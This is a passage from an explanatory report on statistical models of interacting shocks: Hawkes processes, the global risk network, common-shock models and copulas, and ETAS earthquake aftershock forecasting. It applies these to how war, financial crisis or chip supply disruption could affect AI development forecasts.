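In a Hawkes process, two shocks never happen at exactly the same moment. A blockade that stops chip shipments and crashes the stock market on the same day therefore has to be modelled as one shock that quickly triggers the others. This is often good enough for timing, but it doesn't work for effects that are nearly certain. The number of shocks that each shock directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution, so a blockade that triggers one supply collapse on average has a 37% chance of triggering none. Raising the chance of at least one collapse to 95% would require an average of three per blockade. Common-shock models avoid this problem by letting one event cause several disruptions at once.

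The effects of past shocks also add up. Suppose chip makers could survive a war by borrowing, and could survive a credit crisis by selling more chips, but could not survive both together. If a war and a crisis each add nothing to the rate of supply collapses, then in the formula the two together add nothing either. One remedy is to put the sum through a function that stays flat up to a threshold and then rises steeply, which makes the process a nonlinear Hawkes process. *Multivariate Quadratic Hawkes Processes* (2022) instead adds a term for pairs of past events. The usual stability test is then no longer a complete guide to long-run behaviour, because with one kind of event such a process can have a stable long-run pattern and still have an infinite mean rate. The paper's simulations suggest that the same holds for several kinds.

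Other models use thresholds. In *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (2009), each bank, firm or other unit fails when its fragility passes a limit. Its failure makes its neighbours more fragile, so some of them may fail too. In some versions of the model, a small change in the starting conditions makes the difference between a few failures and a general collapse. In the example above, by contrast, a slightly larger entry in G always produces only slightly more shocks. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) applies a related approach to world trade, with countries as the units, to quickly estimate the order of magnitude of financial losses in a global catastrophe.

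The basic model does not track stocks that can run out. If data centre builders hold three months' worth of chips, a two-month blockade may do them little harm, but a second one soon afterwards could stop construction. The model includes the timing of the first blockade but not the number of chips left. A forecaster can add the inventory as a separate variable that falls during a blockade and recovers later, and let the rate of supply collapses depend on it. The matrix formulas then no longer apply, so the forecaster has to rely on simulation.

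### The global risk network

The branching matrix is hard to estimate when there are many kinds of shock. Fifty kinds would need 2,500 entries, which might be feasible to estimate from millions of stock trades but not from wars and famines, which are much rarer. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by taking most of the structure from expert opinion and fitting only three numbers to historical data.

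The opinions came from more than 1,000 experts who contributed to the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks. They rated how likely each of 50 risks was to materialize within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5, and picked pairs of risks they thought influenced each other. Szymanski and colleagues linked two risks if at least one expert had picked the pair. This produced 515 links, so each risk was linked to about 21 others on average.

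In the model, every risk is either active or inactive in a given month, so a risk has a duration, which a shock in a Hawkes process does not. The monthly probabilities are

chance that an inactive risk i becomes active = 1 − (1 − L_i)^(α + βk)

chance that an active risk i stays active = 1 − (1 − L_i)^γ

L_i is the average expert rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and k is the number of linked risks that were active the month before. The parameter α controls how often risks start on their own, β how strongly active risks trigger others, and γ how long risks last.

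Szymanski and colleagues then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. The best fit was α = 0.0030, β = 0.0012 and γ = 3.56. With these values, a risk with a middling rating of 3 has a 0.2% chance of starting in a month when none of its neighbours is active, and a 0.6% chance when five are. Once active, it lasts about a year on average.

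The version with links fitted the history better than the version without them (β set to zero), at the 1% significance level. In long simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at a time with links, compared with 10.75 without. The number also varied more with links, with a standard deviation of 3.7 instead of 2.7.

Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, extended the history to August 2017 and fitted the model to that year's list of 30 risks as well. They found that other risks triggered about three quarters of all activations in both the 2013 and 2017 networks. In the 2013 network, one active neighbour added only about 40% of a risk's own background rate, but a typical risk had about seven active neighbours at once, and together they outweighed the background. When the researchers activated a risk in a simulation,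 its immediate neighbours responded at once, while the effect on the neighbours' neighbours peaked about 20 months later.

In the basic Hawkes process, a triggered share of three quarters would mean a branching ratio of 0.75, much higher than anything in the invented example. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to wars and financial crises, because the better fit shows only that linked risks tend to become active in the same periods, which a common cause would also produce. The links do little to separate these explanations because they connect 42% of all pairs in the 2013 network and 63% in the 2017 one, so the number of active neighbours largely follows the total number of active risks. A shock like the 2008 crash, which moved unemployment, public debt and bank lending together, would look like triggering in this model even if none of the three had affected the others.

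A second comparison gives the model with links less support than the paper suggests. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018), by Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, compares the number of activations in each month with simulations. The most extreme of the 156 months was 1.82 standard deviations from the average in the model with links and 2.67 in the model without them. The paper considers 2.67 a poor match because a month that extreme has only a 0.38% chance. But at that rate, the expected number of such months in 156 is 0.6, so one would not be strange.

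The history also involves many judgement calls. The 2018 paper counts "state collapse or crisis" as active whenever a coup is attempted, whether or not it succeeds. It dates the "War on Terror" from 2001 to 2007, when the British government stopped using the phrase. Many of the other risks, such as income disparity and population ageing, are chronic conditions rather than shocks that could interrupt AI development.

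These chronic conditions dominate the results. Szymanski and colleagues ranked risks by contagion potential, the average number of others that a risk would activate if it were the only active one. Severe income disparity came first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water supply crises and failure to adapt to climate change. However, ranking the risks by the experts' likelihood ratings alone gives the same top four in the same order. The formulas make this overlap likely because the likelihood rating L_i determines both how often a risk starts and how long it lasts. With the fitted γ, a risk rated 3 lasts about a year, but a risk rated 4 lasts more than eleven years, which gives it more time to activate its neighbours.

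The links also have no direction, and the chance that one risk triggers another depends on the target's rating but not on the source. Terrorism and the failure of a major bank would therefore have the same monthly effect on any risk linked to both, and the model cannot capture the difference between a war that cuts off chips and a chip shortage that starts a war.

Even if the model is right, the record may be too short to determine how much of the activity comes from triggering. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, tested the fitting method on simulated fires in an artificial city, where they knew the true parameters. The estimates of α and β had the largest errors, because the data show when a house catches fire but not whether the fire spread from next door. An estimate of α that is too high can offset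 an estimate of β that is too low. When the researchers shifted the two in opposite directions by one standard deviation, the predicted number and length of fires changed by less than 2%. A model can therefore forecast overall activity well even if its estimate of how much comes from triggering is wrong.

The 2018 paper reports errors of at most 20% for the activation parameters of the global network, but this applies only to a combination of α and β. The 20% figure also excludes the one-third of simulated histories with the largest errors.

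Between 2013 and 2017, the fitted influence of economic risks fell, while that of geopolitical and societal risks rose. This is consistent with the recovery from the financial crisis, but some of the change may come from the survey, which dropped or merged about 20 risks. *Heuristic assessment of the economic effects of pandemic control* (2020), which adapted the network to study the pandemic, recommends revising both the risks and the links regularly. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents' top choices for the year ahead were geoeconomic confrontation (18%) and state-based armed conflict (14%). A version of the network for an AI takeoff would need at least one-way links and an entry for chip supply, which the 2013 list lacks.

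## Common causes and copulas

Two shocks can also be linked without either causing the other. Common-shock models represent a single event, such as a blockade, that causes both. Copulas are more general, since they describe how likely two shocks are to occur together, whatever the reason.

### One event, several disruptions

The standard common-shock model comes from engineering. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, considered a machine with two parts and three independent Poisson processes of shocks. One kind of shock destroys only the first part, at rate λ_1. Another destroys only the second part, at rate λ_2, and a third destroys both at once, at rate λ_12. If X and Y are the times at which the parts fail, then

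P(X > s and Y > t) = e^(−λ_1 s − λ_2 t − λ_12 max(s, t))

The last term uses the later of the two dates, because the parts last long enough only if no shared shock happens before then.

Suppose the two parts are the chip supply and the funding of AI companies, and each has a 10% chance of a serious disruption over a decade, or a rate of about 0.0105 a year. If they share no shocks, the chance of both disruptions is 1%. If common shocks make up a quarter of each rate, which means one every 380 years on average, the chance more than triples, to 3.2%. If they make up half, it is 5.4%.

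Marshall and Olkin also compared these results with independence. If each part's own odds stay the same, sharing shocks raises the chance that both parts survive and the chance that both fail by the same amount. Here the chance of a decade with neither disruption rises from 81% to 83%. Shared risks therefore improve the odds of an undisturbed decade for a data centre that needs both chips and funding, but worsen them for a company that keeps two chip suppliers so that one can replace the other.

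One example is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it. Strictly speaking, the first failure triggers the second, but the delay is too short to matter. The same is true of a blockade that triggers a market crash a few hours later.

A common shock need not cause every disruption it could. In *Common Poisson Shock Models*, Lindskog and McNeil (2003) gave each event a probability of causing each type of loss. A blockade might have a 95% chance of causing a supply collapse and a 60% chance of causing a financial crisis. If these outcomes are independent once the blockade has begun, it causes both 57% of the time, only the collapse 38%, only the crisis 3% and neither 2%.

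Over T years, the numbers of losses of types j and k have the covariance

Cov(N_j, N_k) = T Σ_e λ_e p_e(j, k)

where λ_e is the rate of event type e, and p_e(j, k) is the chance that one such event causes both losses. Lindskog and McNeil illustrated this with windstorms that cause an average of 5 losses a year in France and 6 in Germany, or 55 over five years. If no storm ever caused losses in both countries, the variance of the total would also be 55. In their example, however, some storms are pan-European and have a 5/6 chance of causing a loss in each country. The variance is 85 if the two losses are independent within each storm, and 95 if they coincide as often as possible. The expected total is 55 every time. Common shocks can therefore make a record uneven in the same way that triggering does.

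### Sklar's theorem

A common-shock model requires a list of the events that could each cause several disruptions. A forecaster who has only the odds of each disruption and a rough idea of how closely the disruptions are linked can use a copula instead.

Sklar's theorem, from 1959, says that any joint distribution can be split into two ingredients: the separate distribution of each variable, and a copula that joins them. It also works in reverse, so any copula can join any set of separate distributions. In symbols,

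P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F and G are the separate distributions and C is the copula. F(x) is the percentile of the value x, written as a number between 0 and 1, so the copula only ever deals with percentiles. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, explained the idea with dice. Roll two dice and write down the smaller number and the larger one. Renumbering the faces from 11 to 16 changes both distributions, but the way the smaller number depends on the larger one stays the same. The copula describes that dependence.

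Every copula lies between two limits, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v)

The upper limit means two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two chances add up to more than 1. In the windstorm example, 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 2/3, so at least two thirds of pan-European storms must cause losses in both countries.

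The Gaussian copula is the most familiar choice between these limits. It treats each shock as having a hidden stress level that follows a bell curve, with a correlation ρ between the two levels. A shock with a 10% chance happens when its stress level is more than 1.28 standard deviations above average. If ρ = 0.5, two such shocks have a 3.2% chance of both happening.

| How two shocks with a 10% chance each depend on each other | Both happen | Second happens, given the first | Neither happens |
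|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Independent | 1% | 10% | 81% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 3.2% | 32% | 83.2% |
| Full dependence | 10% | 100% | 90% |

The average number of shocks is 0.2 in every row. The hidden stress levels have a correlation of 0.5, but the yes-or-no shock outcomes have a correlation of only 0.25. Raising the correlation between outcomes to 0.5 would require a joint chance of 5.5%.

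### Why one number is enough for two events

Two yes-or-no events have four possible outcomes: both happen, only the first happens, only the second happens, or neither happens. The chances of these outcomes must add up to 100% and match the separate chance of each event, which leaves one free number, the chance that both happen. Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, pointed out that every copula that gives the right value for this number is therefore a possible model of the two events.

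For the two 10% shocks, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives the same 3.2% joint chance as a common-shock model in which the disruptions share about a quarter of their rates. No one could tell the two models apart, even from a thousand decades of yes-or-no records. Genest and Neslehova also derived limits on Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two variables rise and fall together, which runs from −1 to 1. By their formula, a joint chance of 3.2% is compatible with any tau from −0.89 to 0.98. The joint chance therefore barely constrains the rest of the copula, which a forecaster who only cares about these two events doesn't need to know.

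A forecaster who starts from a correlation instead of a joint probability has to choose a copula family, because families with the same correlation give different joint probabilities.

### Tail dependence

Copula families differ mainly in tail dependence, the probability that one variable is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" moves further into the tail. Schmidt compared several families on this measure.

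The Gaussian copula has none at any correlation below 1. The t copula adds a random factor that multiplies both hidden stress levels at once. When the factor is large, both levels are likely to be extreme, so the t copula has tail dependence at both ends even if the correlation is zero. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas have simple formulas:

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

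In both the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, a larger θ means stronger dependence. For positive θ, the Clayton copula has tail dependence of 2^(−1/θ) among low values and none among high ones. It would suit two chip factories whose output tends to collapse together but not to boom together. The Gumbel copula has tail dependence of 2 − 2^(1/θ) among high values and none among low ones, so it suits variables whose high values are harmful, such as financial losses.

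Every copula family in the table below has a Kendall's tau of 1/3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the Gaussian and t copulas. The table shows the chance that the second variable is in its most extreme 10%, 1% or 0.1% when the first is too.

| Copula | Most extreme 10% | Most extreme 1% | Most extreme 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 38% | 29% | 26% | 25% |
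| Clayton, low values | 53% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clayton, high values | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gumbel, high values | 46% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Gumbel, low values | 26% | 7% | 2% | 0% |

For shocks with a 10% chance each, the joint chance ranges from 1.8% to 5.3% depending on the copula family. For shocks with a 0.1% chance each, the largest joint chance is about 250 times the smallest. There are too few extreme decades on record to show which family is right, so the estimate for very rare shocks depends mostly on which one the forecaster chooses.

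### Three shocks, sizes and dates

With three disruptions, the chance of each pair happening together doesn't determine the chance of all three. Suppose that a war, a financial crisis and a supply collapse each have a 10% chance per decade, and each pair has a 3.2% chance of happening together. If the link is a single common shock that causes all three, the chance of all three is about 2.7%. If each pair instead has its own common shock, which doesn't affect the third disruption, the chance is 0.6%. A Gaussian copula gives 1.6%. The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, even though all three models have the same probability for each pair.

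The copula family also matters for the sizes of losses. In the windstorm example, Lindskog and McNeil linked the sizes of the French and German losses from the same storm. A moderate link raised the worst total losses, perhaps by even more than the common storms did.

When common shocks make up a quarter of each disruption's rate, the two disruptions start at the same moment in about three quarters of the decades that contain both. A Gaussian copula applied to the start dates would almost never put them on the same day. The difference matters to a company with six months of cash, which might survive the two disruptions if they started five years apart but not if they started together.

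An ordinary copula also depends on the length of the period. With a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian copula gives a 32% chance of the second shock, given the first, when each has a 10% chance per decade. Applied to yearly odds of about 1%, the same copula gives only 13%. A Lévy copula avoids this problem by joining rates instead of probabilities. If Λ_1 and Λ_2 are the total rates of two kinds of disruption, the Clayton version sets the rate of common shocks at

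λ_12 = (Λ_1^(−θ) + Λ_2^(−θ))^(−1/θ)

When a Clayton Lévy copula with θ = 0.5 links two loss processes with equal rates, common shocks make up a quarter of each rate, whether the forecast covers one year or ten. The copula can also link the sizes of the losses, so it suits a forecaster who wants a common-shock model without listing every possible event.

### The Gaussian copula before 2008

The best-known failure of a copula was in credit markets. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities called collateralized debt obligations and sold them in slices. The senior slice lost money only after defaults wiped out the slices below it, so its value depended on the chance of many defaults at once. Traders commonly estimated that chance with a Gaussian copula, often assuming the same correlation for every pair of loans. Lindskog and McNeil had noted in 2003 that two widely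 used loan portfolio models, from KMV and the RiskMetrics group, also implied a Gaussian copula.

A simplified example shows how fragile such estimates were. Each loan in a very large pool of equal loans has a 5% chance of default, and a senior slice loses money if more than a fifth of the loans default.

| Copula | Correlation | Chance that each loan defaults | Chance that the senior slice loses money |
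|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 5% | 5.4% |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 10% | 6.3% |

Each change on its own makes a loss more than ten times as likely. Lenders had estimated default rates and correlations in years of rising house prices. When prices fell across the United States, mortgages in distant cities defaulted together, and both estimates proved too low. The copula made matters worse because it had no tail dependence, a weakness Schmidt had described in a paper dated December 2006. Critics who blame only the formula overlook the inputs, since doubling the default rate in this example does slightly more damage than choosing the wrong copula.

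### War, pandemic and depression in a 2023 forecast

Dependence between shocks can matter much less when a forecast needs only the probability that AI development escapes all of them. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps towards AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The five technical steps, such as inventing the algorithms and building enough chips, had a combined probability of about 1.1%. The probability of avoiding derailment by any of regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemic or depression was 38%, which brought the total to 0.4%. The technical estimates date from mid-2023 and are no guide to AI progress now, but the shock estimates are still useful as a worked example.

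Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, 90% by pandemic and 95% by depression, which multiply to about 60%. If these are unconditional probabilities, the chance of avoiding all three is at most 70%, the smallest of them, and at least 55%, the value if the three derailments (30%, 10% and 5%) never coincide. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair gives 65%. Across the range from 55% to 70%, their final estimate moves only between 0.37% and 0.47%.

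The chance that all three derailments happen is far more sensitive to dependence between them. It is 0.15% if they are independent and could be as high as 5% if they are not. Someone planning for compound disruption would therefore learn little from the 60% figure.

The two forecasters describe their odds as conditional on the earlier steps. If that were strictly true, the 90% would be the chance of avoiding a derailing pandemic given that no war had derailed progress, and the 95% would assume that neither a war nor a pandemic had. Multiplying the three probabilities would then be correct, however strongly the shocks depend on one another.

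The way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived their numbers doesn't support this reading. For war, they started from forecasts of an attack on Taiwan and of a global war, and raised them because progress in AI might provoke rivals. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline. For pandemics, they multiplied a 95% chance of avoiding a natural pandemic that causes such a delay by a 95% chance of avoiding an engineered one. For depression, they counted one Great Depression in about 200 years, which implies a 10% chance over 20 years, and assumed that half of depressions would delay AI enough to matter.

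At each stage they adjusted the odds for a world on its way to advanced AI, but never adjusted the odds of one shock for the absence of another. The depression rate comes from a history that includes world wars and the 1918 influenza. Their first example of how a severe pandemic could delay AI is that it could cause a recession or depression, so the same chain of events could count against AI twice. The three odds are best read as conditional on AI progress but not on each other, and the range of 55% to 70% applies.

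Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers correct for strongly correlated steps by keeping the probability of the least likely step and setting the others to 100%. For these three shocks, that gives the upper limit of 70%.

### The objections to the forecast

When the paper appeared on an online forum, several readers objected that multiplying the odds of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. One argued that some steps, such as cheap computing and large-scale chip production, were positively correlated, so their joint chance was higher than the product. Sanders agreed that those steps were "massively correlated", but replied that he had already allowed for this in the odds. He would have put chip production much lower than 46% without the earlier successes. This dispute matters more than the one about outside shocks, because if the odds of the five technical steps were unconditional,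 full dependence would raise their joint chance from 1.1% to 16%.

A second objection was to the uneven application of the conditional approach, rather than to the approach itself. If the world had already expanded chip production massively, much of the new capacity would presumably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the war odds might depend too much on where chip factories are now.

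The same reader argued that the paper counted events that could push AI off course but not events that could push it back on. He suggested a 5% chance each for an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AI, and an investment boom, which raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% each would raise it to about 3%, although he admitted that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to get back on schedule. Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include such events and that doing so would give much higher numbers.

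This objection also affects the modelling of shocks, because a war might speed up AI as well as slow it down. Another reader saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make advanced AI by 2043 more likely. The same reader thought that about one in ten financial crises, not one in two, would seriously delay AI in such a world, since research output and the size of AI models had not visibly fallen after past crises. That would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by depression from 95% to 99%, and the product for the three shocks from 60% to 62%. The replies are convincing on the correlation between technical steps, but much less so on the missing favourable events, which change the answer far more than any copula between war, pandemic and depression could.

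### What a copula leaves out

A copula does not represent the direction of causation. In the example of two shocks that each have a 10% chance, the chance of a financial crisis given a war is 32%, and so is the chance of a war given a financial crisis. If the shocks had different probabilities, these figures would differ, but only because one shock is more common. A branching matrix has a separate entry for each shock's effect on the other.

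A copula for yes-or-no outcomes also does not show when the second shock will arrive. If a war begins in the second year of a takeoff, a planner wants to know whether the danger of a credit crisis is greatest next month or in five years. In a Hawkes process, the kernel specifies how the added risk changes over time after the first shock. A copula for the dates could show that wars usually come before crises, but the same pattern would appear if a third event caused both with different delays.

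Common-shock models do include an explicit cause, but a shock doesn't change the rate of later shocks. In Marshall and Olkin's model, two parts that have both survived for five years are as likely to survive the next five as two new parts. When shocks can repeat, as in Lindskog and McNeil's version, the rate of shocks is the same the day after a blockade as the day before. In a Hawkes process, the rate stays higher for months or years after the blockade.

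A forecaster who needs only the chance that two shocks both happen by the end of a decade doesn't have to model whether one triggers the other. Updating the forecast after the first shock, or estimating how much a bank rescue would help, does require a model of triggering. A model can also combine common causes with triggering. For example, a blockade could cause a supply collapse and a financial crisis at the same moment, and each could then raise the rate of further shocks.

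## Earthquake aftershock models

Seismologists have tested self-exciting models more thoroughly than anyone else, because every large earthquake gives them a new set of aftershocks to forecast. Their standard model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which Ogata published in 1988. It is a Hawkes process in which every earthquake, including an aftershock, can trigger others, and larger earthquakes trigger more. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for their forecasts.

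### Three laws in one formula

ETAS combines three regularities that seismologists had already found in earthquake records. The Omori–Utsu law describes how aftershocks die away. Fusakichi Omori reported in 1894 that their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, and Tokuji Utsu added an adjustable exponent, p, in 1961. Scaled so that the area under it is 1, the law is

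ν(s) = (p − 1) c^(p−1) / (s + c)^p, with p > 1

where s is the time since the earthquake and c is a short delay that keeps the rate finite at the start. This is the power-law kernel again, without the part that sets the number of aftershocks. With illustrative values of p = 1.2 and c = 0.01 days, 60% of an earthquake's direct aftershocks arrive on the first day and 80% within a month, but 8% arrive more than ten years later. Utsu and others did observe aftershocks continuing for ten years or more after large earthquakes, as Laub and colleagues note.

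Whole earthquake sequences fade more slowly than the direct aftershocks of a single earthquake, because aftershocks trigger further aftershocks. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates decay exponents between 0.72 and 1.08 for four episodes of a destructive sequence in central Italy in 2016 and 2017.

The productivity law gives the average number of earthquakes that an earthquake of magnitude m triggers directly:

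η(m) = k × 10^(α(m − m_0))

Here m_0 is the smallest magnitude included in the model, k is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of that size triggers, and α controls how quickly that number grows with magnitude.

The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the distribution of sizes. The share of earthquakes with a magnitude of at least m is

P(M ≥ m) = 10^(−b(m − m_0))

The value of b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 5 or more. Forecasters also set a maximum magnitude or make the largest magnitudes rarer than b alone implies.

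The first two laws give ν and η in the earlier rate formula for shocks of unequal strength, λ(t) = μ + Σ η(m_i) ν(t − t_i). Each new earthquake's magnitude follows the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of what triggered it. Ogata's later version also includes locations, and aftershocks become rarer farther from the earthquake that triggered them.

### How aftershocks grow with the main shock

Averaging η(m) over earthquakes of all sizes gives the branching ratio. With no upper limit on magnitude, and α below b, it is

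n = k b / (b − α)

If α is at least as large as b, the average is infinite unless magnitudes have an upper limit. Without one, the rarest earthquakes would trigger so many others that the chains would never die out.

Suppose k = 0.1, α = 0.8 and b = 1, and magnitudes run from 3 to 8. The upper limit on magnitude lowers n from 0.5 to 0.45. Each direct aftershock therefore starts a cluster of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, earthquakes on average, which gives the following totals.

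| Magnitude of main shock | Direct aftershocks | All aftershocks | Chance that at least one is as large as the main shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 6% |
| 6 | 25 | 46 | 4% |
| 7 | 158 | 288 | 2% |

Each one-unit increase in magnitude multiplies the number of aftershocks by 10^0.8, or 6.3, but makes the main shock ten times rarer. Small earthquakes together therefore trigger most aftershocks. In this example, earthquakes between magnitude 3 and 4 directly trigger 41% of all aftershocks, and those above 7 only about 6%. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, however, a forecaster can ignore nearly all other recent earthquakes. This is the heavy-tailed triggering described earlier.

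The last column follows from drawing each magnitude independently of the trigger. Seismologists call an earthquake a foreshock if a larger one follows it, so they can apply the label only afterwards. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) gives the example of a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in Japan in March 2011, which counted as the main shock until the magnitude 9.1 earthquake that caused the tsunami struck two days later.

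### Eleven years of next-day forecasts in California

The most demanding tests are prospective, meaning that the models issue forecasts before the earthquakes happen. Between August 2007 and August 2018, an international group, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, ran 27 models this way, producing 51,625 forecasts that each covered the next 24 hours in California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that occurred, concentrating on the 21 time-varying models designed for that threshold.

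Only two of the 21 models were consistent with the observed number of earthquakes when the test assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 were when it assumed a negative binomial distribution, which allows a larger variance. For example, one version of ETAS forecast about 678 earthquakes over its period of operation, and 579 occurred. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation would be 26, so the forecast would be nearly four standard deviations too high.

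The wider distribution is more reasonable because triggering makes earthquake counts more variable than a Poisson process allows, but a wider distribution also makes the test easier to pass. The percentage errors are a better guide to practical accuracy. Nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the observed total. Fifteen matched the earthquakes' locations, and nearly all matched the distribution of magnitudes.

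Every available model forecast too few earthquakes on the days of the three largest earthquakes in the test's main case studies, and on the first day of an earthquake swarm near Brawley. Large earthquakes usually occur when the estimated rate is low, and the models could not update their forecasts until the next midnight. After the largest earthquake, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah event of 2010, the forecasts remained too low for the first two days. In most of the other sequences, over 80% of the models gave acceptable daily counts during the following two weeks.

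Bayona and colleagues also measured how much the models improved on a fixed map of earthquake rates, using a logarithmic scale on which zero means no improvement. ETAS and STEP, a related aftershock model, both scored about 5.9 in the period that included El Mayor–Cucapah. In the quieter final period, from 2016 to 2018, the best score was 1.9. During the months around the Brawley swarm, the leading models had no statistically significant advantage over the fixed map.

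Some researchers attribute the Brawley swarm to fluid pumping at a geothermal field. If they are right, much of the swarm had a common cause outside the earthquake record, which a model of triggering could not have predicted. By contrast, the magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa in 2014 triggered no earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, although the example in the table would give an average of about five. Even when a shock's size is well measured, what it will trigger therefore remains very uncertain.

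### Official aftershock forecasts

USGS issues a forecast about 20 minutes after most earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the United States and its territories, and updates it 75 times during the first year, according to *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*. Most of these forecasts are automatic. They usually start with the simpler Reasenberg–Jones model, which attributes all aftershocks to one main shock and uses typical values for the region.

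This simplification caused problems in Puerto Rico. USGS issued a Reasenberg–Jones forecast after a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in December 2019, which turned out to be a foreshock of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 7 January 2020. *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast* describes how USGS switched to ETAS four days after the main shock because so many aftershocks were large. Twelve aftershocks reached magnitude 5 or more in the first year. *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* reports that people were still experiencing aftershocks every month.

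Estimates for rare, large aftershocks are much less stable than expected totals. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities* describes a case in which forecasters estimated a 0.65% chance of triggering an earthquake on the Garlock fault when they treated the main shock as a single point. When they represented it as an extended rupture, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1%, depending on how far south the rupture reached.

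Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Aftershock forecasting* that forecasts based on how a main shock changes the stress in the surrounding rock sometimes match statistical models but do not yet outperform them.

### Comparisons with neural networks

A neural point process replaces the fixed formulas of ETAS with a neural network that learns from past earthquakes how the earthquake rate changes. Stockman and colleagues tested five such models on Californian records, and none outperformed ETAS. They could run the full simulation test on only two of the five. Across five datasets, the observed number of earthquakes fell within the forecast range on 88% to 96% of days for ETAS, 69% to 86% for one neural model and 0.5% to 88% for the other.

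The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods and worst during large earthquake sequences. None of them used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last 20 events, so a major earthquake could drop out of their input within hours. Earlier researchers had missed this weakness partly because a popular benchmark based on Japan excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period included the country's largest recorded earthquake and its aftershocks.

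Two models from 2026 do better. Xiong and colleagues fed the output of ETAS into a neural network, and the combination forecast timing better than ETAS alone for 55% to 58% of the earthquakes in three test periods of the Italian sequence. It also had the best average timing score on five Californian datasets. These tests were retrospective, and the Italian percentages come from settings that suited the new model. Its advantage depended on records of very small earthquakes, down to about magnitude 1.2. When the history included only earthquakes above about magnitude 2.3, ETAS was often as good or better. The network also did not consistently improve on the Gutenberg–Richter law for magnitudes, so the recent history helped to forecast when the next earthquake would come but not how large it would be.

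*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) introduces QuakeGen, which generates maps of future aftershocks the way image generators produce pictures. Zhu trained it on 2,046 sequences and tested it on 80 main shocks from 2024 and 2025, giving it the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks each time. It placed later aftershocks more accurately than the Reasenberg–Jones model, mainly because it learned that they follow the fault instead of spreading in a circle. The Reasenberg–Jones model is easier to beat than ETAS, but in southern California QuakeGen also matched versions of ETAS tuned to each area. It forecast too few aftershocks for the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake, the largest in the test, and Zhu points out that such large events are rare in the training data.

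### What carries over to wars and financial crises

A model of wars may also need a long memory, which makes it doubtful to assume a quiet start, but the earthquake values of p and c are not evidence of how quickly a war's effects fade. The EarthquakeNPP version of ETAS multiplies the power law by a slow exponential decay, which eventually ends the memory. A forecaster of wars could do the same, but would have very little evidence for choosing the cut-off.

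A triggered shock can also be larger than its trigger. A border clash may lead to a great-power war, and the failure of a minor bank may start a global crisis. Planners should therefore not assume that the first shock is the worst. The probability of a larger successor depends on the distribution of shock sizes, and the percentages in the table apply only to the invented earthquake example.

The Californian tests suggest that a self-exciting model would be more useful after a shock than before it. In a ten-year takeoff, it might be most useful for revising the odds of a financial crisis once a war had begun, but it would give little warning of the war itself.

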